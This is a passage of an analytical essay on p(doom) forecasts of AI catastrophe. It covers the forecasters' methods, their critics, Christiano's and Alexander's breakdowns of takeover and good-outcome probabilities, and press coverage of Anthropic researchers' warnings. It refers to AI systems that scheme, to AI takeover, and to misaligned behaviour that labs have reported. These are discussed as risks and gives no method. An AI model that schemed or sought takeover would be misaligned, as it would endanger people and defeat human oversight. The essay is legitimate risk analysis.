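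The essay by titotal lists several reasons to expect inflated estimates. One is self-selection, which affects AI researchers in general as well as safety specialists. Another is that a high p(doom) can signal commitment among people who work on AI safety. The essay also lists biases in the other direction, such as expecting the future to resemble the present or avoiding frightening information. It doesn't give the size of these effects, so the lists can't show whether the estimates are too high overall.

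Narayanan and Kapoor also blame the logarithmic score, which gives an infinite penalty to anyone who puts 0% on something that then happens. They think this pushes uncertain forecasters towards the top of their range. In a footnote, they add that the score rewards people for reporting the mean of their range, though the median might be closer to what they believe.

The mean is the right number to report, though. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that the real risk is one in a million and a 40% chance that it is 5%. Her median is one in a million, but on her own beliefs the probability of the catastrophe is

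0.6 × 0.000001 + 0.4 × 0.05 ≈ 2%

An insurer who shared her beliefs and charged for a one-in-a-million risk would expect to lose money.

### Reasons owed to the public

A government that restricts people because of a forecast has to explain the forecast, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that it has to get that explanation from the forecaster. They regard it as a core principle of liberal democracy that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Explanations matter most when a policy imposes a heavy burden that falls more on some people than on others.

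Their example is a restriction on open AI models, which developers release for anyone to download and modify. The people and companies that benefit from these models would have to give something up. An official who told them only that Hubinger's estimate is over 10% would give them no reason to accept the restriction, and they could answer that LeCun's is under 0.01%.

Jake Gold, a software engineer, makes a related complaint about Hubinger's post in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026). He writes that most non-technical people hear "10%" from the head of alignment science and assume it is an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting AI extinction. He contrasts this with epidemiologists during the COVID pandemic.

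The Covid-19 pandemic is a good test of the reply that other policy also rests on judgement. In 2020 governments closed schools and businesses while the fatality rate was still uncertain, so democracies sometimes restrict freedom before the numbers are settled. But officials could point to counted deaths and full hospitals, and their critics could argue about that evidence. The reply therefore shows that policy doesn't require precise probabilities, but it doesn't justify relying on a p(doom) offered without supporting evidence. A government could justify safety tests by citing the misaligned behaviour that Anthropic and OpenAI have reported in their own models, without giving any probability of extinction.

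The legitimacy argument can also be made against building superintelligence, because a company that builds it may be imposing a risk on people who never agreed to it. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, told The Irish Times in September 2026 that the people who carry most of the risk are not the ones making the decisions, and likened the decision-makers to bankers in the 2008 financial crisis. The belief that AI is safe enough to build is also controversial, and reasonable people reject it. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who call for restrictions. That political principle is defensible, but it treats letting companies continue as the neutral choice, which many people who worry about AI would dispute.

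### What Narayanan and Kapoor accept

Their conclusion is narrower than the essay's title might suggest. They don't object to forecasting AI catastrophe as an academic activity, and they think the forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. They want forecasters to explain how they reached each forecast, so that officials can see that it did not come from a validated model, but they don't ask forecasters to stop publishing. Their new introduction says they aren't accusing anyone of intending to mislead.

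They also value forecasting in general. Narayanan advises an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament. The essay recommends forecasting AI milestones, such as test results or effects on the economy, because the outcomes become known and forecasters can build a track record.

Forecasts of AI milestones are useful only if the milestones are well chosen. In 2024 Metaculus users gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure but thought it meant little, because the question defined intelligence by performance on graduate exams in maths, physics and computer science.

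### The estimate behind a refusal

Critics who give no probability can still rely on one. Narayanan and Kapoor urge governments not to restrict AI development, and write that restrictions would probably increase existential risk. *A case for nuanced risk assessment* asks how large that increase would be. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that 15% is about a thousand times higher than any p(doom) they would call techno-optimist, which puts their threshold for optimism near 0.015%. They could hardly have chosen that threshold without some idea of which risks are large, though it is not their own p(doom).

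Another reader of the essay wrote that uncertainty weakens the arguments on both sides. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions would raise it. This objection succeeds. Narayanan and Kapoor promised to defend their claim in a later essay, but a defence would have to rely on the kind of judgement they distrust in others. The objection does not make the published estimates more reliable, though, because if everyone is guessing, all the guesses can be bad.

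Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by describing herself as techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as evidence that experts turn vague fears into numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. They would rather "cut the charade of quantification". But the experts were bewildered only because Khan gave a number. If she had just called herself an optimist, nobody would have known that she saw a 15% chance of catastrophe.

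Numbers also let readers check whether someone's beliefs are consistent, even if nobody can check them against the outcome. The Metaculus manager's reply unintentionally gives an example. It describes a hypothetical person who puts the risk from AI at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to a major AI-assisted cyberattack, and would raise the risk to one in a thousand after such an attack. Those figures are inconsistent because the attack scenario alone contributes a risk of 1% × 0.1%, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the person's original estimate.

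### Wide ranges and high stakes

Unreliable estimates don't justify treating a risk as zero. Suppose an official can't choose between 0.01%, 1% and 10% and gives each an equal weight. The average is about 3.7%, high enough to matter a great deal. But the 10% estimate accounts for nearly all of that, and without it the average is about 0.5%, so the official still has to judge how seriously to take the highest estimate.

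Trying to be modest can also make an estimate far too high. titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about supervolcanoes being asked how likely a huge eruption at Yellowstone is within 50 years. He doesn't want to sound overconfident, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, roughly 700 times lower. The wording of a question can shift answers even further. In a survey titotal cites, the public's median probability of extinction from AI was 2%. When researchers gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for a "1 in X" answer, the median fell to 1 in 30 million.

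A wide range of risk estimates can still be enough to choose some policies. Requiring AI companies to report serious incidents could be worthwhile even if the risk of extinction is tiny, because it would also help with fraud and hacking. Narayanan and Kapoor favour government policies of this kind, which help even if the risk is negligible. But suppose that halting AI development would do 1% as much harm as the catastrophe and would halve the risk. Counting only those two harms, a halt is worthwhile if the risk is above 2%. The tournament's AI experts put the risk above 2% and its superforecasters put it below, so the range can't settle whether to halt.

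Such differences matter more in expected-value calculations, which multiply the size of a loss by its probability. If extinction counts as an almost infinite loss because it prevents all future lives, even a minute probability of it outweighs everything else. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. They add that even without infinities, a 1% risk to billions of lives could seem to justify draconian measures.

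In a recent example, Gowers writes that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. That is correct if he means 0.1 percentage points. If he means 0.1% of a 10% risk, the figure is about 800,000, and if the mathematicians' work has no effect, it is zero. He offers no evidence for the size of the reduction. But he was discussing whether mathematicians should volunteer to work on AI safety, which is a private decision of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor accept. A government would need much better evidence to ban a technology based on the same calculation.

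### Attention and power

Other critics focus on how people use the forecasts. In *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026), data journalist Amanda Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and argues that a famous expert's reputation takes the place of a method. She also thinks predictions of extinction draw attention away from harms AI is already causing. The AI Incident Database has collected over 1,600 reports of harm or near harm, including a scam that used faked videos of Canada's prime minister to take nearly $1 million from an 86-year-old woman.

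Present harms deserve attention, but they are not evidence that the future risk is small. If attention is limited, people also need a way to compare dangers, and without rough probabilities they may focus on the most vivid one. Shendruk's article also shows how careless reading can change an estimate. It quotes Hubinger's words "within the next decade" but then restates his estimate as a risk by 2030, a date The Irish Times also uses. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% risk over a decade would be about 4% by late 2030.

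In a September 2026 *Financial Times* column, Tim Harford asks what p(doom) forecasts are for. People make predictions as small talk, to attract attention, or to build a reputation. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, did well by advertising his successes, even though his method wasn't very good.

Harford also argues that an accurate forecast can be useless. He retells a story about planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast world demand for computing power in the 1980s and 1990s. Their figures might have been perfectly accurate, but they hadn't considered whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. Harford wonders whether exchanging p(doom) estimates helps people start serious conversations about AI or avoid them. His objection is strong against a number presented alone but weaker against Carlsmith's report, which explains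 what has to go wrong and so lets readers ask what would prevent each step.

Véliz's *Prophecy* (2026) argues that predictions are "power moves" much more than attempts to acquire knowledge. According to El Español's *¿Es la IA el nuevo oráculo de Delfos?* (2026), she holds that every prediction is a guess, contains wishes, involves power, has limits that nobody can overcome and can do harm. She accepts that statistics are useful. In The Maybe's podcast *Beware the AI Prophets*, she agrees that a weather app whose 60% forecasts are right 60% of the time can give a very good educated guess about rain. But she maintains that a prediction is never a fact and often works as a disguised command.

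An executive who predicts that every company will depend on AI is encouraging companies to buy it, and their purchases make the prediction come true. Véliz (2026), in *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, advises people to ask who benefits from a forecast and warns that executives may frighten the public into giving them more power over the technology they are building.

Her questions are worth asking of Anthropic or OpenAI, but the answers can't show whether a forecast is right. A company can profit from a true warning, and Hinton and Coxon both left AI companies around the time they spoke out. Unlike sales talk, a prediction of extinction gives people who believe it a reason to prevent it from coming true. Véliz herself finds it hard to do without estimates. In a passage from *Prophecy* quoted by The Irish Times, she compares one group's 30.5% chance of AI killing most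 of humanity by 2200 with the much lower figures from the 2022 tournament. She writes that the predictions vary widely "because we are clueless", but she thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth.

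## The case that p(doom) is the wrong question

Some of the people most worried about AI would like everyone to stop exchanging p(doom) figures. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can estimate the risk well enough to guide government policy, but the critics in this section mostly object to the question itself, because even a good answer would do little to help someone decide what to do.

### Yudkowsky's objections

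Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to p(doom) in a thread on X, which the LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces in full. He writes that he spent two decades telling people to stop trading made-up AI timelines at parties, and that they then invented p(doom) to trade instead.

His first objection is that "you want action-conditional doom". The risk depends on what people do, so a useful estimate has to name the action. Suppose an adviser thinks the risk is 10% if governments stop companies from building superintelligence and 60% if they don't, and thinks governments are equally likely to do either. Her p(doom) is 35%. A president deciding whether to stop the companies needs the 10% and the 60%, because the 35% averages over the choice he is about to make. Quoted alone, the 35% also makes it sound as if his decision can't affect the risk, as it couldn't with an earthquake.

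Yudkowsky also points out that people with the same number may have "wildly different models" of the problem. One person might reach 50% because she is sure superintelligence would kill everyone but thinks governments have an even chance of preventing it from being built. Another might reach 50% because he is sure it will be built but thinks researchers have an even chance of making it safe. She would campaign for a ban, while he would fund technical research.

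Yudkowsky raises two further objections, both about the people giving the numbers. He describes p(doom) figures as rough log-odds, a scale on which going from 1% to 10% is as big a step as going from 90% to 99%. He thinks forcing intuitions into this form may do "violence to your own mind", and he avoids it himself. His book gives no percentage. He also says most people can't express such a number meaningfully because they haven't had even basic training in calibration, which means matching their probabilities to how often things happen.

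Finally, he compares the social role of p(doom) to that of "some sort of weird astrological sign", which doesn't help people think calmly about the facts.

The LessWrong user Orthonormal replied that Yudkowsky had helped start the habit with "Death with Dignity", a 2022 post that described humanity's chances in log-odds. Yudkowsky answered that the post was about fighting for changes in the log-odds, and that he had never tried to give an absolute number in it. This fits his first objection, since a change in the odds measures what an action achieves.

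Yudkowsky's claim about damage to people's thinking is the least supported. One commenter had seen him make it many times but had never found a longer defence, and thought that clarity and the chance to compare numbers mattered more. Another, who had some sympathy with Yudkowsky, saw a number as a summary of someone's thoughts, like the last sentence of an essay, from which a listener learns very little about the reasoning.

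### King on ambiguity and group membership

In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King (2024) calls the term "actively harmful" to discussion of the risk and wants people trying to reduce that risk to drop the term entirely. He describes his post as speculation informed by a lot of arguing on Twitter.

King first objects that p(doom) is ambiguous. It can mean the chance that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, within 80 to 200 years, or shortly after someone builds AGI or superintelligence, and he says there are about ten other readings. People who choose different readings argue about different things. Over a short window, they may disagree about whether today's language models can lead to AGI at all. That dispute is irrelevant to an estimate conditional on superintelligence, which depends on how hard superintelligence is to align.

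A commenter on King's post gives an example of how different definitions of doom can hide a real disagreement. Alice and Bob both think AI will very probably take power from humanity without killing everyone. Alice counts this as doom and says 90%. Bob counts only extinction, says 5%, and adds that building AI is worth the risk. Alice concludes that Bob expects people to stay in control. They actually expect the same outcome, but Bob is willing to accept the loss of control and Alice isn't. They haven't discussed that disagreement because Alice misread Bob's 5%.

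King also thinks the term is a poor way to persuade people. Most people find both explicit probabilities and the idea that AI could kill everyone strange, and may reject both if they hear them together. Campaigners warned about climate change, nuclear war and asteroids while leaving most of the probabilities to academics. King recommends telling a general audience that AI is "risky" or that we are gambling with our lives.

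This advice brings back the problem Sherman Kent found with vague phrases. A commenter also warned that "It's risky" invites the reply that all technologies are risky and we are still alive, which is hard to answer without talking about probabilities. King was happy to discuss probabilities once the other person had raised the subject, so his advice is mostly about how to begin a conversation.

King's third complaint is that people use a high p(doom) to show that they belong to the group worried about AI, which makes it harder to discuss the probabilities honestly. Outsiders can then treat "doomers" as a single bloc and dismiss all of them when one makes a bad argument. A commenter answered that the belief itself identifies someone as part of the group far more than the word does, so dropping the word would change little. King replied that people often react more to familiar phrases than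 to ideas, though neither had much evidence.

*In partial defence of p(doom)* offers some support for King, though it defends the term. The post describes asking employees of leading AI companies for their figure, and treats an answer under 1% as a sign that the employee doesn't know the arguments or is "maybe dumb in some ways". Someone who expects that reaction has a reason to give a higher number or to say nothing.

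The same post also gives a reason to ask the question. If an employee answers 80%, the writer can skip the case that AI is dangerous and talk about what people in that job should do. The writer thinks the number is of little use between people who already know the arguments, but that it helps strangers quickly find out where they disagree. When the physicist Max Tegmark debated the policy analyst Dean Ball on Liron Shapira's show, Tegmark put his p(doom) above 90% and Ball put his below 0.1%, and no choice of definition is likely to explain the whole gap.

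### Christiano's three answers

In April 2023 Paul Christiano, who then ran the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, published a post giving his views on "doom". People had misinterpreted some numbers he had given on a podcast, so he answered several versions of the question separately. He used "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Probability | Parts |
|---|---|---|
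| AI takeover | 22% | 15% from systems that humans build; 7% from smarter systems that those systems build later |
| Most humans die within 10 years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover; 9% for other reasons, such as a more destructive war |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within 10 years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover; 9% deaths without a takeover; 15% other failures, such as a permanent dystopia |

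The 22%, 20% and 46% can't be added together because the outcomes overlap. The 22% for takeover includes 11 percentage points in which most humans die, and the 20% includes the same 11 points. Counting them once gives 22 + 20 − 11 = 31, and the 15 points for other failures bring the total to 46.

In about half of the takeovers Christiano envisions, most people are still alive ten years after powerful AI arrives. He thinks such a future might not be terrible, but humanity would have given up control of its destiny, and he expects it to be pretty bad on average. Someone could accurately report his p(doom) as 11% by counting only deaths caused by an AI takeover, or as 46% by counting every irreversible failure.

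Journalists had a similar choice when Christiano appeared on the *Bankless* podcast that spring. The headline of TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* put his estimate of the chance of doom at 50%. Futurism's *AI Caramba* reported his estimate of 10% to 20% for a takeover that kills much of humanity. Both figures came from the same interview, and TechRadar printed the lower one further down the page. The 50% was also conditional, since Christiano was describing the period shortly after AI reaches human level. Online lists of p(doom) figures now put his at 50%.

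Christiano warned readers not to rely on these numbers, which he called best guesses meant to communicate his beliefs rather than the output of a calibrated model. Only the 15% had much to do with his job, and he didn't recommend deferring to even that one. He might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after without having learned anything new, and he told readers to treat the figures as having half a significant figure. At that precision, the difference between 22% and 20% is meaningless, and the second digits are useful mainly for making the parts add up.

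Splitting the question still left some ambiguity. When a reader asked what counted as "dying", Christiano said that by "most humans" he meant more than half. He also admitted that he had been imprecise in adding up the 46%, because he had treated the 9% as if it were a probability of extinction.

### Asking for a policy

Yudkowsky suggests asking instead, "What is the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction?" The answer shows much more than a probability does about how someone thinks the problem works. Someone who answers "a few safety tests" disagrees with someone who answers "a worldwide ban, enforced by the United States and China" about how hard AI is to control.

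*AI 2040* (2026) is a scenario in which the US and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published it after *AI 2027*, their scenario about how superintelligence might arrive. The group calls *AI 2040* "a recommendation, not a prediction", though it considers the plan plausible enough to aim for. A reader can agree with the plan, or dispute a particular part of it, without first settling on a p(doom).

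Several commenters on *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* found his replacement question hard to answer. One asked whose policy he meant, since a UN treaty, a US regulation and a change of heart among the leading researchers are very different. Another pointed out that no policy prevents extinction with certainty, and asked whether the policy should bring the risk down to 50%, 10%, 1% or zero. A third compared this to refusing to say how to fix a door because a new hinge would only probably work.

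The door comparison fails because people know from experience what a new hinge does. Commenters interpreting Yudkowsky's question gave very different standards for a sufficient policy. One suggested that a policy is sufficient once AI extinction is no longer close to the top of civilisation's priorities. Another proposed reducing the risk to about the background risk of nuclear war. A third remembered Yudkowsky accepting any solution that left a 50% risk or less, but couldn't find where he had said so. A policy that meets the 50% standard could be far too weak for the others, so people who answer Yudkowsky's question still need to say what probability they would accept.

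Anyone deciding whether to support the plan in *AI 2040* also needs probabilities. If the agreement between the governments collapsed halfway through, the race that followed might be faster and more dangerous than the one it had delayed. The case for the plan depends partly on how likely that is.

### Probabilities for different situations

One commenter under Yudkowsky's thread takes a middle position, arguing that anyone who works on preventing an AI takeover should have a model of the situation that gives at least a rough probability. The commenter constantly thinks about what the risk would be if AI systems turn out to scheme (to pretend to share their developers' goals while working towards others), if they don't, or if a responsible company leads its rivals by three years. Another comment describes the general form of these estimates as the probability of a bad outcome given some facts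 about misalignment and some strategy for reducing the risk.

A small grid with invented numbers shows what this adds:

| Probability of takeover | Developers race | A responsible developer has three years of lead |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems scheme | 60% | 20% |
| AI systems don't scheme | 10% | 5% |

If scheming has an even chance either way, the risk is 35% in a race and 12.5% with the lead. If a race has a 70% chance, the overall risk is

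0.7 × 35% + 0.3 × 12.5% ≈ 28%

The grid can help a funder choose between projects. Research that cuts the chance of scheming from 50% to 40% would lower the overall risk from 28% to about 24%, while a policy that raises the chance of a three-year lead from 30% to 40% would lower it only to 26%. A funder who knew only the overall risk couldn't make this comparison.

*In partial defence of p(doom)* gives a personal p(doom) of about 80%. Most of the other 20% comes from the chance that the US government prevents anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely. This implies that the writer thinks catastrophe is nearly certain if the government doesn't act. Much of the 80% is therefore a forecast of what the US government will do, though a reader who saw only the number might take it as a judgement about the technology.

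The conditions attached to an estimate need to be stated as carefully as the meaning of "doom", as a discussion under Christiano's post shows. A reader put the risk above 95% without an effective intervention. Christiano replied that he would say perhaps 50% with no policy effort. He then clarified that this figure covered only AI systems built by humans, for which his overall estimate was 15%. If nobody ever made any effort, he added, the chance of an eventual takeover might be 80% to 90%.

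The 95% and 50% estimates were for different conditions, so they didn't disagree as plainly as they seemed to. The reader had meant the chance of catastrophe if whatever people tried turned out to be insufficient. That condition almost assumes a catastrophe, since one usually follows when measures fail to prevent it, barring luck. Christiano doubted that "no effort" was even a fully coherent condition, because companies also make AI safer to sell a good product.

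Even a forecast with a clear condition can mislead people about what a policy would achieve. Governments might agree to halt AI development only after a frightening accident, which would itself be a sign that AI is hard to control. Catastrophe could then be more common in futures with a treaty than in futures without one, even if signing always lowers the risk. Hospital patients likewise die more often than other people, largely because they were already ill. A government needs to estimate the risk if it signs the treaty as things stand now, rather than the average risk across all futures with a treaty.

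### When an overall figure is still useful

King's complaint about ambiguity applies only to estimates that don't specify which events they cover. He advises speakers to say exactly which future events they mean when talking to someone who understands probability. Christiano's post does that, and the commenter who works with conditional risks sees nothing wrong with asking for someone's probability of AI takeover.

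Yudkowsky's demand for estimates conditional on specific actions is strongest when the person asking can change the outcome. An overall figure doesn't show a US president how much his own decision matters, which is the most important thing for him to know. A student deciding whether to work on AI safety will barely change the total risk, so her estimate is almost the same whatever she chooses. An overall figure can help her compare AI with other problems she might work on, provided she knows which event and period it covers.

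The objections about intuition and training also count against conditional estimates. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, refused to give an interviewer his p(doom) because he wasn't very confident in his answer and thought that asking for off-the-cuff numbers "falsely implies that they matter more than they do". Someone in his position would be no better prepared to fill in a four-cell grid. The person who posted Yudkowsky's thread suggests giving a range instead, no narrower than the speaker's calibration justifies.

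Comparing the risks of two scenarios may be easier than estimating the overall level of risk. Someone who can't say whether the risk in a race is 20% or 60% may still be confident that a careful company with a three-year lead would reduce it. That is enough to prefer the lead if securing it has no downside. If securing it means slowing down the whole industry, people also need to know roughly how much it would reduce the risk.

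## The case for publishing a good-outcome estimate as well

When someone publishes an overall p(doom), strangers may judge them by it, even if it is carefully defined. The number covers only the worst futures, so readers have to guess what the author expects from the rest. Publishing a p(flourishing) as well reduces that guesswork.

This could be called the caricature argument. It has no standard published version, so the steps below are a reconstruction:

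1. A p(doom) of, say, 20% describes only part of what its author expects.
2. Readers who see only the 20% may fill in the rest with a stereotype. They take the author to be certain of disaster, or to dislike technology.
3. A p(flourishing) of 70% is hard to reconcile with either stereotype.
4. A critic who still calls the author a prophet of doom has to leave out half of what the author published, and anyone can point out the omission.

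Publishing a good-outcome estimate is most useful for answering the charge that a forecaster dislikes technology, because a p(doom) doesn't show whether the forecaster wants AI to succeed. It is less useful for answering the charge that the forecaster is certain of doom. A p(doom) of 20% already leaves 80% for other futures, and a reader who overlooks that may overlook a second percentage too.

Publishing p(flourishing) can also correct readers who are too optimistic. The Irish Times ended its article on Hubinger's estimate by joking that the odds of humans still existing by 2030 are "almost 90 per cent". Someone who gives doom 10% and flourishing 15% would think most of that 90% falls short of flourishing. Publishing both numbers wouldn't protect someone who gives doom 60% and flourishing 10%, but it would give readers a more accurate picture.

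### Scott Alexander's list

Scott Alexander, the blogger who defended probabilities for unique events, has published estimates for both catastrophe and good outcomes. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander (2026) explained that he wanted one list to refer people to after "a minor spat over someone misinterpreting my AI beliefs". That is a reason to publish a whole view instead of a single number, but he doesn't claim that the good-outcome figures in particular prevent such misinterpretation.

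The Astral Codex Ten post defines a point of no return, after which people would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity. Alexander sees a 20% chance that the first AIs past this point will want to do that, given companies' current safety efforts. If companies did only what normal commercial incentives encourage, he would put the chance at 50%. Even if those AIs don't eliminate humanity, he sees an additional 30% chance that something else permanently limits humanity's potential. The AI might be partly misaligned or serve a regime with abhorrent values, or a nuclear war or engineered disease might come first.

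He also gives a 40% chance that the world of 2100 will look like utopia to the people living in it. That 40% includes a 20% chance that it will look like utopia to us as well.

| Outcome | Alexander's figure | Share of all futures |
|---|---|---|
| The first AIs past the point of no return want to eliminate humanity | 20% | 20% |
| They don't, but humanity permanently loses potential in some other way | 30% of the remaining 80% | 24% |
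| 2100 looks like utopia to its inhabitants and to us | 20% | 20% |
| 2100 looks like utopia to its inhabitants but not to us | 40% minus 20% | 20% |
| Anything else, if none of these overlap | not given | 16% |

The two bad outcomes combine to

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.44

Alexander introduces the "additional 30%" with "if the first AIs... don't eliminate the human population", so the more natural reading is 30% of the remaining 80%, for a total of 44%. Reading it as 30 percentage points would give 50%. He gives his p(doom) as 20% in the same post, so he seems to use the term for elimination alone. If existential catastrophe includes every permanent loss of potential he has in mind, his p(doom) is more than twice that figure.

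The categories may also overlap. Alexander's examples of a utopia that only its inhabitants would recognise include very effective "breads-and-circuses" that keep people happy while they lose important parts of the human condition. That could also count as permanently curtailed potential. If all such futures belong in both categories, the bad outcomes and the utopias together cover 64% of the possibilities instead of 84%, and the middle outcomes grow from 16% to 36%. The estimates also differ in date, since the two for utopias are for 2100 and the others have no deadline. His timelines leave some chance that the point of no return comes after 2100.

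Even with these problems, readers learn much more from the list than from "20%". Alexander thinks a world we would call utopia is only as likely as one in which powerful AIs want to eliminate us. Someone who knew only his p(doom) might miss this and assume he expected a good future with one serious danger in the way. But he also expects that, without a catastrophe, a dictatorship or a permanent underclass, superintelligent AI could end scarcity and work on problems such as disease, which few people hostile to technology would write.

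A longer list also gives hostile readers more to quote. Alexander puts the chance at 66% that the singularity (his term for the period of runaway AI progress) is "intimately related to the universe being a simulation". Anyone who wanted to make him look ridiculous could quote that instead of his p(doom).

### How the press reported Hubinger and Coxon

Hubinger's September 2026 post is a useful test of the caricature argument because he gave a probability for a bad outcome, over 10% within the next decade, but none for a good outcome. He also wrote in the post, which TechSpot reproduces in full, that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

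Hubinger was replying to Jacob Coxon, who wrote in his resignation post that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Coxon gave a date but no probability, and he was describing what other people believe is possible. Someone who puts the risk by 2030 at 1% could agree with his statement. Hubinger gave a probability, but for a period that ends around 2036.

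According to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Did Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resign?*, Coxon also wrote in his thread that recent incidents had made him more optimistic about cooperation between American AI companies. But he didn't think the world was on track to prevent a global race, and he thought preventing one might require a temporary ban on improving what models can do.

Some headlines reported Hubinger's estimate accurately. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* and Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* both included the event, the ten-year period and the fact that the estimate was above 10%. CBS News left the ten-year period out of its headline. SFist, a San Francisco site, left out "more than" in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026), and the article's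 summary added the condition "without proper safeguards".

That addition could change the estimate a great deal. If there were a 50% chance of proper safeguards, and they removed the danger, a 10% risk without them would mean an overall risk of 5%. Hubinger had not stated that condition, but he had said that Anthropic lacked a plan, which may be where the phrase came from.

Other reports blended the two men's statements. Novara Media's headline, *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*, gives no probability, and its quotation seems to join the first half of Coxon's sentence to Hubinger's time period. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) opens by reporting that three researchers had warned AI could destroy humans "this decade", which was Coxon's date. The Irish Times attributed the forecast to a "whistleblower", which fits Coxon much better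 than Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic.

The same confusion probably explains why The Irish Times and Shendruk dated Hubinger's estimate to 2030. "By the end of the decade" and "within the next decade" sound alike, and Hubinger began his post by calling Coxon "correct", so a hurried reader could easily conclude that he endorsed the date too. PBS softened Coxon's claim, reporting that "some" people working on AI believe it could "threaten human life" by then.

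Publishing a p(flourishing) would not have prevented any of these mistakes, which concern the date, the condition and the speaker. Hubinger could have guarded against the most common one by writing "by 2036". Novara Media's headline could leave readers thinking that he expected everyone to die. A good-outcome number might have helped prevent that impression, but his 10% should already have done so.

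### What a second number would have changed

Most of the hostility toward Hubinger was about his post as company communication rather than its pessimism. According to Axios, people widely treated the post as either a disastrous communications mistake or a calculated attempt to market Anthropic through fear, weeks before the company was due to sell shares to the public. The writer Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found Hubinger's response more shocking than Coxon's resignation. Newport's title presents one employee's estimate as a threat from the company, although Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* had pointed out that Hubinger was giving his personal view.

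If Hubinger had added that he saw a 60% chance of a wonderful future, readers who suspected marketing would have taken the estimate as more marketing. Those who thought he was describing a threat might have concluded that Anthropic was willing to risk everyone's life for that future. Axios compares his post to Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Few passengers would be reassured if the announcement also gave a 60% chance of an excellent flight.

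The extra number could also have partly explained why someone who sees such a large risk would keep working at an AI company. It would not have been a full explanation, because Hubinger might think AI has a good chance of going very well and still think that Anthropic makes that outcome less likely. Coxon's explanation of why people stay doesn't depend on a high p(flourishing). In a passage quoted by Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*, he wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves".

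The episode suggests that insiders who give numbers should expect a large and unfamiliar audience. Fortune (2026) counted Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable departure or mass statement about safety from leading AI companies since 2023. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of such companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Fortune listed Hubinger's public support and his 10% estimate among the differences in Coxon's case.

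### Amodei's missing 75%

At an event in Washington in September 2025, Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of Axios, asked Dario Amodei for his p(doom). Amodei said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well".

Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) includes both of Amodei's figures in its text, but only the 25% in its headline. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* does the same, though the article describes Amodei as more focused on the 75%. Windows Central weakened the good-outcome figure to a 75% chance that AI won't doom us. A year later, Axios cited Amodei's 25% to show that Hubinger's position was common among leading people in AI. It left out his 75%, although he had given both numbers at an Axios event.

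These are only a few articles, but they show a weakness in the caricature argument. The original reports included the good-outcome figure, but their headlines left it out, as did a later summary of his views. VandeHei had asked about doom, so an editor had a fair reason to put that answer first. But people nearly always ask about doom, so a speaker who volunteers a second number should expect it to be reported less widely.

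Amodei's two figures also add up to 100%, which leaves nothing for middle outcomes. He may expect the future to be either terrible or wonderful. Some people who worry about AI think this way because they believe a superintelligence will either destroy what people value or help them achieve nearly all of it. Or he may have subtracted 25 from 100 and described the rest as "really, really well". In that case the second number adds no information, and Windows Central's version of it is close to what he meant. A speaker can avoid this ambiguity by giving the middle outcomes a probability too.

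Other executives have described the good outcome without a number. Axios reported that Elon Musk, who has put his p(doom) as high as 20%, said in July 2025 that "most likely it'll be good". Google's Sundar Pichai said he was optimistic about p(doom) scenarios but that the underlying risk was "actually pretty high". Such remarks soften a speaker's image, but they are vague in the way that troubled Sherman Kent. "Most likely" could mean 55% or 80%, and "good" could mean anything from survival to utopia.

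### How audiences react to two-sided messages

Research on persuasion gives the caricature argument some indirect support. A one-sided message presents only the case for a conclusion, while a two-sided message also presents the opposing case. *How message appeals and prior product use influence information processing* divides two-sided messages into refutational ones, which argue against the opposing points, and non-refutational ones, which mention those points without answering them.

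The evidence is better for messages that contain a rebuttal. *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success* reports that earlier work found these messages more credible and persuasive than one-sided ones. According to *How corrective messages persuade in AI era*, some early studies found two-sided messages less effective because the opposing arguments raised doubts. Later research on misinformation found that they can work well if they acknowledge what the audience believes before rebutting it, and one study found them especially effective among people with the strongest false beliefs.

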